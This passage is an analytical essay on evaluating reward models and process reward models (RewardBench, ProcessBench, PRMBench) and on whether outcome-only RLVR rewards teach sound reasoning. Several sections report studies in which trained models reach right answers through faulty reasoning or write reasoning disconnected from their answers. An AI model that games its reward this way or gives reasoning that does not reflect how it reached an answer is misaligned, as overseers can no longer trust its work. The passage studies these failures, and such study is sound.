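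The two test sets behind that comparison come from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). One contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The other has 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instruction-following. The researchers assume that "expert humans would always prefer correct answers over incorrect ones". If they're right, the two readings agree wherever an answer can be checked and the raters are experts.

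The researchers then used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the response it scored highest, labeled "chosen", with one of the others, labeled "rejected". They trained a copy of Llama on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

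According to Frick and colleagues, accuracy at predicting votes was the best guide to which trained model people would like, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Among the checkable subjects, mathematics was the best single guide. Its correlation with the final ratings, calculated from their published scores, is about 0.75, against 0.41 for code. With only nine models, the 95% interval around 0.75 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the experiment can't really show that accuracy at predicting votes is a better guide than accuracy on mathematics. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings.

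This is about the best evidence there is for the extension claim, but the outcome it measured was another set of votes. If reward models that are good at mathematics produce chatbots that people like, the reason may be that people like good answers, as the quality reading holds, or that skill at mathematics happens to indicate how well a model predicts people, as the preference reading holds. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, accuracy at predicting votes became a slightly worse guide to them, while accuracy on checkable answers remained as good a guide as before. This favours the quality reading, because correctness seems to account for a part of the votes that isn't about style.

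Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, most of which had answers that a program can check. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The scores were a less reliable guide to the results of full training. In that experiment, 17 reward models were used with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a language model that began with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores between about 50 and 69 each raised that average to around 60. One with a score of nearly 73 raised it only to 54.5, apparently because the reward model came from a different base model than the language model being trained.

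Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and performance after training, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. However, they tested only four reward models, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Counselling is further from mathematics than any of these tasks. In *PRMB* (2026), reward models' ranking on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.63 with how well they chose counselling replies (p ≈ 0.07). But *PRMB* scored replies by their similarity to a reference counsellor's, which is one person's idea of a good answer.

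There is also evidence that training can make a reward model better at judging correctness but worse at predicting preferences, or the reverse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted their test items into correctness tasks and preference tasks and taught a reward model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Teaching it to consider many criteria raised its accuracy on preferences by 1.1 points and lowered its accuracy on correctness by 2.0. Teaching it to solve the problem first raised accuracy on correctness by 0.6 points and lowered it on preferences by 2.3. The trade-off is not fixed, because after a further round of reinforcement learning, the model that solved the problem first was more accurate on both than the ordinary model had been before that round.

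### Whose standard the benchmarks apply

A defender of the quality reading can point out that these benchmarks would make no sense if reward scores were only about preferences. When a reward model gives the faulty rounding function the higher score, developers count this as an error because 2.5 should have become 3, whether or not raters liked the function. They are holding the model to a standard beyond preference, and the quality reading explains why.

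The reply is that people can judge a score by something it was never meant to measure. An opinion poll may correctly report that most people believe something false. If a reward model predicts that raters will rate a well-formatted wrong answer highly, and they do, it has done what it was trained to do. Developers who want correct answers may still want to replace it, even though its prediction was right.

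Lambert's statements are consistent with both views. The *RewardBench* definition of a good reward model refers to verified answers. His book, however, describes preference training as largely about style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", and leaves checkable tasks to RLVR. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, he calls performance very subjective because what counts as a good response depends on the user's context and goals.

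The benchmark builders' choice of standard matters little for arithmetic, because any competent builder would choose the same one. It matters more when a response can be good in one way and bad in another. Malik and colleagues write that it is unclear whether a poor response that follows an instruction is better than a good one that ignores it. They avoided the question by taking all four responses to a prompt from the same language model and removing instructions that badly damaged the writing. They also left out types of safety questions on which developers disagree. High accuracy on the remaining items therefore shows that a reward model gets the cases the builders considered clear right.

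The same selection removes nearly every comparison between two correct answers. RM-Bench comes closest to having what such comparisons need, since it includes three versions of the correct answer to each problem: one short, one long and one formatted. But all nine of its comparisons per problem pair a correct version with an incorrect one.

RewardBench 2 has a small section, called Ties, for questions with several correct answers. One of its 102 prompts asks for a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the earlier solutions to the primes problem score 3 for the clear one, 1 for the muddled one and 0 for the wrong one, they pass the first test but fail the second, because the muddled solution is only 1 point above the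 wrong one and 2 points below the clear one. Raising the muddled solution's score to 2 would pass both tests. The rule sensibly penalizes a reward model whose scores differ more between "red" and "green" than between right and wrong answers. It doesn't address whether the clear solution should score higher than the muddled one.

Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, built a benchmark for code that does go beyond correctness. Its roughly 8,900 pairs cover eight programming languages, and many of them ask which of two programs is faster, uses less memory, is easier to read and maintain, or is more secure. The accuracies of some of the reward models, in percent, were:

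| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 84.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 56.2 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, judges the correctness of programs well, but on their readability it scores close to the 50% that guessing would give. AceCodeRM, built for code, scores below 50% on readability. These results count against the completeness claim as well as the extension claim. If skill at judging correctness were enough to rank code by overall quality, these models should have done far better on qualities other than correctness.

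The last row shows that a model can learn the other criteria when its training data include them. Paul and colleagues trained their Themis models on more than 350,000 pairs covering all five criteria. Running two programs can settle which is faster, but for readability the researchers relied on people's choices. Most of the readability pairs come from changes that developers made to their own code and their projects accepted, with the newer version counted as better. Several language models had to classify each change as intended to improve style.

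## ProcessBench: right answers reached by wrong reasoning

An answer checker passes any solution with the right final answer, even if its reasoning is wrong. To build ProcessBench, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), of Alibaba's Qwen team, had people with doctoral-level training in mathematics read solutions step by step and mark the first mistake. These readers found mistakes in many solutions whose final answers were right.

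### Finding the first error

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models from 2024. The problems come from GSM8K and three harder sets: MATH, which has competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which go up to olympiad level. A language model split each solution into steps of similar scope, numbered from 0. The model being tested reads the problem and the steps, then outputs the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none.

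Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because it is often unclear whether the steps after it are right. If a solution calculates $x = 2$ where $x$ should be 3, the next step may apply valid algebra to the wrong number.

One of the problems asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. A solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct starts well. Step 0 recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 subtracts 360 to get $\cos 208^\circ$. Step 2 uses the identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$ to turn this into $\cos(-28^\circ)$, and step 3 turns that into $\cos 28^\circ$. But the identity in step 2 is false. The true one has a minus sign:

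$$\cos(180^\circ - \theta) = -\cos\theta.$$

An angle of 30° is enough to check this, since $\cos 30^\circ$ is about 0.87 and $\cos 150^\circ$ is about −0.87. The label for this solution is therefore 2. Step 3 is correct on its own, because $\cos(-28^\circ)$ equals $\cos 28^\circ$. The correct identity, $\cos\theta = \cos(360^\circ - \theta)$, gives $\cos 208^\circ = \cos 152^\circ$, so $n = 152$. The final answer is wrong, so an answer checker would have rejected this solution too.

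The annotators' guidelines list four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands a concept or the problem
- completeness errors, where a condition or justification that the solution needs is missing

Zheng and colleagues did not require the annotators to record which kind of error they had found, and encouraged them to use their own expertise beyond the list.

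A model's score on each problem set combines two accuracies, $a$ on the solutions with an error and $b$ on those without, in a harmonic mean called the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on error-free solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones, so a model that does badly on either gets a low score, and one that approves everything scores zero. *GPRM* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct approved 96.3% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 19.0% of the faulty ones. Its F1 score was 31.7, whereas an ordinary average would have been 57.7.

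### Right answers with errors behind them

Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, the annotators found the following:

| Problem set | Solutions with a right answer | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

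An answer checker with a perfect key would pass all 521 of the faulty solutions.

These shares describe a balanced sample of solutions from older models. The researchers kept the weakest and strongest models from dominating the sample, so 51.8% does not estimate how often a current model reaches a right answer by wrong reasoning. The increase with difficulty is more likely to hold for current models, because it appeared in every model that wrote solutions.

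*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the problem, Alice chooses a set $A$ of positive integers. Bob lists every finite nonempty set of positive integers whose largest element is in $A$, and his list has 2,024 sets. The task is to find the sum of the elements of $A$.

For each $a$ in $A$, there are $2^{a-1}$ sets with $a$ as their largest element, since every smaller number can be in or out. So the powers $2^{a-1}$ have to add up to 2,024, and

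$$2024 = 1024 + 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8.$$

This makes $A = \{4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11\}$, with a sum of 55.

The model wrongly subtracts 1 from each count to exclude the empty set, which was never included. It then assumes that $A$ consists of the numbers from 1 to $n$. It finds that $n = 10$ gives a total of 1,023 and $n = 11$ gives 2,047, chooses $n = 10$, and adds the numbers from 1 to 10, which also gives 55. With this $A$, Bob's list would have had 1,023 sets.

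In another example, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct makes an algebra error and gets the wrong cubic equation for $k$. It tries $k = 5$, gets 60 where it needs 0, tries again with the same result, and still answers 5, which is correct.

### How the labels became definite

Many of the labels were harder to settle than a false identity, which anyone can check. The annotators hesitated over problems they were not sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions and answers. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined them until three gave the same label. If no three agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% of the solutions overall.

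Annotators disagreed mostly about solutions with errors. In Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 47.8% of the solutions that were ultimately labeled as having an error, compared with 80.1% of those judged correct.

At least three of the five annotators found an error in each discarded solution, but they disagreed about where it was. A solution was discarded when no label got three votes, so at most two annotators could have found it correct. Counting the discarded solutions as faulty would therefore raise the shares in the table. If the 30% discard rate also applied to Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, the annotators would have read about 714 of these to end up with 500, and at least three annotators would have found an error in 473 of them, or 66%.

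However, experts who disagree about where the first error occurs also disagree about whether particular steps are acceptable. If two experts mark step 2 as the first error and two mark step 5, the second pair has accepted step 2. The discarded solutions contained many such disputed steps, so a high score on the remaining solutions does not show that every step in mathematics is clearly right or wrong.

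The researchers also removed the few solutions, under 1%, that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find. Presumably the annotators had missed an error or the reference answer was wrong.

The three experts agreed that the cosine identity was wrong because it fails at 30°, and it would still fail if all of them had missed it. This is a reply to a defender of the preference reading, who could say that these labels only record what the experts agreed on. That objection is stronger where the alleged error is a missing justification.

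### Scores in 2024 and 2026

Most process reward models did badly when the benchmark came out. The best one, which Zheng and colleagues had themselves trained on PRM800K's human step labels, averaged 56.5 across the four problem sets. Math-Shepherd, trained on continuation labels, got 31.5. General language models prompted to look for errors, called critic models, could do much better. GPT-4o got 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini 87.9.

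More recent scores are surprisingly modest. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude-4.7-Opus. The top score in its table is still o1-mini's from 2024, which *GPRM* also lists. These results don't show that models have become worse at checking mathematics, because both newer models worked from a prompt alone, and their scores may depend on the prompt and on how much reasoning the model does first. Labeling errors may also lower scores, since a critic loses points if it finds a real error that the annotators missed. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels are probably wrong, particularly for olympiad problems.

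For their main result, Fan and colleagues had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters read solutions, write out its thoughts, label each step as right or wrong, and predict whether the final answer was right. They based the reward only on the prediction about the final answer. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, although the model received no labels showing which steps were wrong.

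They explain this with an inequality. Let $Y$ be the true labels of the steps, $D$ whether the final answer is right, $Z$ the model's written thoughts, and $R$ its internal representation of the solution before it starts thinking. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the amount of information the model's thoughts contain about the steps. It must be large if the model can't predict at a glance whether the answer is correct (the first term on the right side is large), its final prediction is rarely wrong (the second is small), and knowing which steps are correct nearly determines whether the answer is correct (the third is small). Lucky solutions like the one to Alice's problem make the third term larger.

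On tasks where a model uses tools or deals with a customer over many turns, a bad step doesn't always ruin the result. The same training helped less on these tasks, raising the share of cases in which the model found the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%. The extension claim has the same weakness, because how much a final result shows about the steps that led to it depends on how closely the two are linked.

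### Does rewarding answers teach sound reasoning?

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K to compare feedback on final answers, the kind RLVR gives, with feedback on the reasoning. Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers and needed less labeling. But getting correct reasoning steps required feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. The researchers reduced the rate of wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the rate of faulty reasoning among solutions with right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

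*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding right answers encourages correct reasoning anyway. Suppose a share $c$ of a model's solutions to a problem have correct reasoning. These reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and the others with probability $\beta$. The key assumption is that $\alpha > \beta$.

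Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of solutions to the same problem. It gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$. Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In the first version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that in a large group the average advantages are

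$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct reasoning}, \qquad -\frac{c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for incorrect reasoning}.$$

The first is always positive and the second always negative, so correct reasoning should become more common.

For example, if $c = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, then 54% of the answers are right, $\sigma$ is about 0.5, and the average advantage is 0.72 for correct reasoning and −0.48 for incorrect reasoning.

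An incorrect derivation that reaches the right answer has an advantage of 0.92, the same as a correct derivation that reaches it. Incorrect derivations have a negative average advantage only because 70% of them reach a wrong answer. Any bad habit that produces the right answer more than 54% of the time will also become more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, and that training may reinforce biases the model already had.

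In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. Both had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from the AIME, an American competition. When a single right answer counted as solving a problem, the original model caught up with the trained one after enough attempts. This is a weak test because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore had a language model judge the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 problems, however many attempts the models had. The difference was smaller on two easier sets, and on Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the trained model was no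 better.

Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training problems correctly almost every time, but on the median problem, only about 70% of the right answers had correct reasoning. Training can't fix the rest, because the model learns nothing more from problems it always gets right.

Ding and colleagues report a less favorable result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the same collection and used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to check for faulty reasoning. The trained model gave more right answers as training went on, but the share of those answers with faulty reasoning stayed at about 30%. The other group also ended at roughly 30%, but saw the share fall during training. This difference may be due to the different models they trained or the different judges they used.

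Ding and colleagues also tried to lower the share of right answers reached by faulty reasoning. They gave a right answer a reward of 1 if its reasoning was sound and 0 if it was faulty, and they gave a wrong answer −1. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, a reward of 0 is above average, so training still reinforces right answers with faulty reasoning. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, 0 is below average and these answers become less likely.

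With a 32-billion-parameter model, this lowered the share of faulty reasoning among right answers from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.4% on the 2024 test and from 29.5% to 33.5% on the 2025 test. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where guessing is easy, the share of faulty reasoning fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. The researchers also read 20 right answers per model on each test. The number with faulty reasoning fell from 4 to 2 on AIME 2024, from 1 to 0 on AIME 2025 and from 10 to 7 on GPQA-Diamond. These samples are tiny, but they show the same pattern.

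When the researchers instead rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the model learned to write down only the steps it was confident about and skip the uncertain ones, so its reasoning had fewer wrong steps but more gaps.

Two more studies find that training on answers can leave a model's written reasoning disconnected from its answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks. To test whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning short at various points and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. To test whether a reader could follow the reasoning, they removed the answer and checked whether GPT-4o-mini reached the same conclusion with and without seeing the question.

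The first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training and the second on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the reasoning had contributed little to the answers. On one task, rearranging a matrix, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. But neither measure tests whether the steps are correct, and a false argument would score high on both if the model relied on it and stated it clearly.

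Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, used chess, where an engine can check the reasoning. They first taught two 8-billion-parameter models to compare candidate moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and choose the best. Then they trained the models with a reward for the chosen move but none for the analysis. After this training, the model based on Llama found the best move in 54.1% of positions, up from 21.5%, but it chose the move its own analysis rated highest in only 31.2%, down from 97.8%. With an added reward for accurate analysis, those figures were 54.5% and 98.5%.

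They repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, with these results in percent:

| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic steps | Answer matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 44.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
| Then rewards for answers | 76.0 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Then rewards for answers and reasoning | 76.3 | 90.5 | 88.9 |

When only answers were rewarded, the arithmetic improved slightly, but the reasoning matched the answer less well. The abstract wrongly describes the arithmetic as getting worse.

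The findings can be reconciled because the effect of rewarding correct answers depends on the task. The reward favors sound reasoning when such reasoning is the model's most reliable way to reach correct answers, as it probably is on AIME problems. When a small model can pick a chess move or rearrange a matrix without the written steps, the reward doesn't favor sound steps, and they can become unsound.

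### Checking the whole derivation

ProcessBench refutes one version of the completeness claim, that the quality of a mathematical solution depends only on whether its final answer is right. A defender of the claim has a good reply, that correctness applies to the whole derivation and the answer checker checked too little. The solution to Alice's problem contains a false count and an unfounded guess, which are errors regardless of anyone's preferences. The reply also strengthens the existence claim, because whether a derivation is correct is a fact that can settle some comparisons between two solutions with the same right answer.

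The reply works less well for completeness errors. In a third example from Ding and colleagues, the task is to find $a + b + c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are distinct numbers such that $x^2 + ax + 1 = 0$ and $x^2 + bx + c = 0$ share a real root, and $x^2 + x + a = 0$ and $x^2 + cx + b = 0$ also share one. Qwen3-1.7B assumes that both shared roots are 1 and gets the correct answer, −3. Ding and colleagues count this as faulty reasoning because the model never justified the assumption.

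But the assumption is true. The model had already written that if the first shared root is $r$, the second is $1/r$. This second root solves $x^2 + x + a = 0$, and it also solves $x^2 + ax + 1 = 0$, because the two roots of that equation multiply to 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $(a-1)(1/r - 1) = 0$. If $a$ were 1, $x^2 + ax + 1 = 0$ would have no real root, so $r = 1$.

A teacher would want to see those lines, while an expert reader might fill them in without noticing. They can agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about whether the solution contains an error, because they expect different amounts of explanation. When Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on ProcessBench solutions with right answers, it caught 97.9% of the faulty ones, but about three in ten of its objections were to solutions that the annotators had passed. The researchers noticed that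 models like this one tend to object to minor issues such as unsimplified fractions, though whether a solution has to simplify 12/36 depends on convention.

Checking the derivation also only partly helps to rank the clear and muddled solutions to the primes problem. The muddled solution at first leaves out 2, so the rule of marking the earliest error, taken literally, counts against it. But a muddled solution with no errors would tie with the clear one.

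A skeptic might object that the reasoning doesn't matter once the answer is right. Philosophers call this the swamping problem. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way. Zagzebski (2003), in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, compares a true belief to a cup of espresso, which tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. If sound reasoning is good only because it tends to produce right answers, it seems to add nothing to an answer that is already right.

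Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that a reliable method makes further true beliefs more likely, since people tend to use the same method again. In Alice's problem, for example, if Bob's list had 2,025 sets, the sound method would add 1 to $A$ and give 56, while the model's method would still produce the numbers from 1 to 10 and give 55. The higher AIME scores that Ding and colleagues got by penalizing lucky answers also fit this reply.

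This gives even someone who cares only about answers a reason to value sound reasoning, since it helps with later answers. A reader without an answer key has a further reason, because the derivation is their only way to tell whether 55 is right. When the task is to prove a theorem, the statement is given at the start and the derivation is the whole response.

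## PRMBench: correct steps marked as errors

A step in a derivation can be true without advancing it. For example, the step may restate the question, include a remark that everything looks right, or repeat a division from two lines earlier. ProcessBench did not instruct its annotators to mark such steps as errors, but PRMBench, a 2025 benchmark for process reward models, labels them as errors. Both used PRM800K, an older dataset in which OpenAI had left open whether such steps count as errors.

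### Three labels for a step

To create PRM800K, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people read solutions that a GPT-4-based model had written to problems from the MATH set. The training data contain about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The labelers chose between three labels:

- neutral, if the step is reasonable in context, correct and easy to verify
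- positive, if it is all of that and also moves towards the solution
- negative, in every other case

Some steps labeled negative are correct, because OpenAI told labelers to reject a step if they would need pencil and paper to check it. OpenAI considered such a step not explained well enough.

The line between positive and neutral is also a matter of judgment. In one example from the instructions, the problem is to find the last digit of $2^{10000}$. A solution that starts by listing 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 is making progress, because the last digits repeat in a pattern. If it keeps listing powers without identifying the pattern, it is no longer making progress, and the labeler should switch from positive to neutral. According to the instructions, the switch could reasonably come anywhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$.

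Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels so that they could "defer the decision about how to handle ambiguity". The decision hardly affected how often they picked right answers. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, then took the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. They got 78.2% right when they counted neutral steps as correct and 77.4% when they counted them as incorrect, a difference of four problems.

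Multiplying the step scores penalizes extra steps a little. If every step gets 0.97, a seven-step solution scores 0.81 and a nine-step solution scores 0.76, even if all nine steps are correct.

When Zheng and colleagues trained their own reward model on PRM800K, they counted neutral steps as correct, which matches how ProcessBench treats redundancy.

### Errors written to order

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, started from PRM800K solutions that were correct throughout. They gave GPT-4o a solution and a description of one kind of error, and told it to work that error into the solution. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels. Its nine categories fall under three headings:

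- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules applied where they don't hold, and false statements made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and plausible-looking traps. It also includes alternative solutions with no errors, which test whether a model wrongly objects to them.

Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent checked 10% of the items and judged over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable. Their instructions asked whether the altered solution was "exactly wrong". That question doesn't suit a solution whose only fault is an unnecessary true line.

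One problem is to work out how many dollars 1,000,000 lire would be worth, given that a scoop of gelato in 1992 cost 1,200 lire in Italy or 1.50 dollars in the United States. The original seven-step solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 to get 0.00125, then multiplies by 1,000,000 to get 1,250. The altered solution has nine steps. Step 4 repeats the division to confirm it, and step 7 repeats the multiplication. Both steps are correct and the answer is still 1,250, but PRMBench counts both as errors.

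Song and colleagues also used this problem as an example for GPT-4o. That version lists step 8, "That's the final answer," as an error, although the same sentence counts as correct in the original solution. In another example for GPT-4o, the explanation of the supposed error reads "The reasoning is still correct but less efficient."

Elsewhere in the benchmark, checking an answer counts as correct. One problem asks for the price of a pencil, given that three pencils and an eraser cost 1.24 dollars and five pencils and an eraser cost 1.82 dollars. In one solution, the model finds 29 cents and then checks it by substituting it into both equations. This is one of the alternative solutions, so all its steps count as correct. But the definition of redundancy covers any step that could be removed without making the solution incorrect, and the pencil check fits it as well as the gelato check does.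 The definition also doesn't account for how useful a check is. The pencil check is arguably more useful, because it is a different calculation from the one that produced the answer and so is more likely to expose a slip.

The circular reasoning category contains something closer to a real mistake. One problem gives $x^2 - x - 1 = 0$ and asks for $x^3 - 2x + 1$. The altered solution assumes that the answer is 2, substitutes it, and declares the assumption verified, without explaining where the 2 came from. Song and colleagues class circularity as a form of redundancy, but an objection to this solution would be to its logic.

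### Scores close to guessing

Song and colleagues tested 25 models, including ordinary process reward models and general language models prompted as critics. Three volunteers set the human scores on 450 items. Some of the results were:

| | Overall | Redundancy | Circularity | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| Gemini-2.0-thinking | 68.8 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
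| o1-mini | 68.8 | 65.6 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 73.9 |
| Average of 14 open process reward models | 57.7 | 50.5 | 52.9 | 60.0 |

The score combines two F1 scores, one for finding errors and one for recognizing correct steps. Unlike ProcessBench's F1 score, each combines precision (how many of the model's verdicts of that kind are right) with recall (how many of the steps of that kind it finds). Song and colleagues write that they designed the weights "to maximize the differentiation between different models", but the score in the published results weights the two equally.

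They give 50 as the score for random guessing, which holds only for a particular kind of guesser. Suppose a share $e$ of the steps are labeled as errors and a guesser flags a share $q$ of all steps at random. The expected score is approximately

$$S = \frac{eq}{e+q} + \frac{(1-e)(1-q)}{2-e-q}.$$

If $q = e$, this is exactly one half. In the redundancy category, about 13% of steps are labeled as errors. Flagging 13% of steps at random scores 50, tossing a coin for each step scores about 42, and approving every step scores about 46.

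The Qwen model scores 50.4 on redundancy because it flags only 5.4% of the redundant steps and 2.6% of the others, although it is good at finding false statements. This is poor performance by the benchmark's labels, but the redundant steps are true, so a developer who wanted scores to track correctness would want them left unflagged.

The general language models also had an easier task. Their prompt asked for two scores per step, one for validity and one for redundancy. In one example in the prompt, a repeated line gets the highest possible score for both. An ordinary process reward model gives each step a single score, so it can mark a step as redundant only by scoring it as if it were wrong.

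This affects the ranking. The Qwen model beat Gemini and o1-mini on soundness and on sensitivity, where it scored 77.0 against their 75.3 and 75.5. It finished behind them overall because of simplicity, which accounts for about a quarter of the items. Song and colleagues conclude that the best open process reward models lag behind leading general models, but in this comparison that conclusion depends on counting redundancy as an error.

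The ranking also depends on the weights. GPT-4o scored 66.8 overall and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.5. GPT-4o was better at finding errors (an F1 of 46.7 against 39.4) and worse at recognizing correct steps (86.9 against 91.5). If finding errors counted for a quarter of the score instead of half, the Qwen model would lead by 78.5 to 76.9. Weights chosen to spread out the models' scores would make the benchmark better at distinguishing models, but someone would still have to decide separately how bad it is to miss an error compared with rejecting a correct step.

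Song and colleagues also built versions for biology, chemistry and physics. In biology, the larger Qwen model scored 80.6 on soundness and 42.8 on redundancy, so it does poorly on redundancy outside mathematics too.

More recent training has narrowed the gap a little. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 12,000 pairs. The model's overall score rose from 65.5 to 67.3, with redundancy up from 49.1 to 52.5 and circularity up from 55.0 to 63.2. Much of the gain came from simplicity, while soundness slipped from 71.0 to 70.7. *MedPRMBench* (2026) trained a reward model for medical reasoning, and that model's weakest category on PRMBench was also redundancy, at 52.8.

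*MedPRMBench* also tested the model that Zheng and colleagues had trained with neutral steps counted as correct. It scored 58.3 on PRMBench, well below Skywork-PRM-7B's 65.1. On ProcessBench, however, Skywork's model scored 42.1 and trailed by 14 points. Redundancy can't explain all of this reversal, because ProcessBench also has much harder problems. Still, the two benchmarks would lead a developer to choose different models, even though both are meant to test how well a model judges steps.

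### The same models picking answers

Song and colleagues had process reward models choose the best of eight solutions to each problem, and compared the models' success with their PRMBench scores. For seven models on two sets of mathematics problems, the correlation (Somers' D) was −0.05. Somers' D is 1 if every pair of models ranks in the same order on both tests, and −1 if every pair ranks in opposite orders. Of the 21 pairs here, ten ranked in the same order and eleven in opposite orders.

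They take this as a warning that process reward models can be good at picking right answers while missing bad steps. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on labels that predict whether a step will lead to the right final answer, scored only 47.0 on PRMBench but picked the right answer slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% against 73.4%).

But the correlation of −0.05 is weak evidence, because all seven models got between 72.7% and 75.1% of the answers right, and chance could easily have changed their order. The correlation was 0.28 in the fuller comparison, which used all 13 process reward models and four sets of problems. Among 13 general language models, it was −0.15.

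There is also little reason to expect a strong correlation for the redundancy items. A redundant step doesn't change the answer, so failing to notice one doesn't make a model worse at picking answers. A model that marks solutions down for double-checking might even pick worse answers, if solutions with checks are more often right.

### Is a redundant step a defect?

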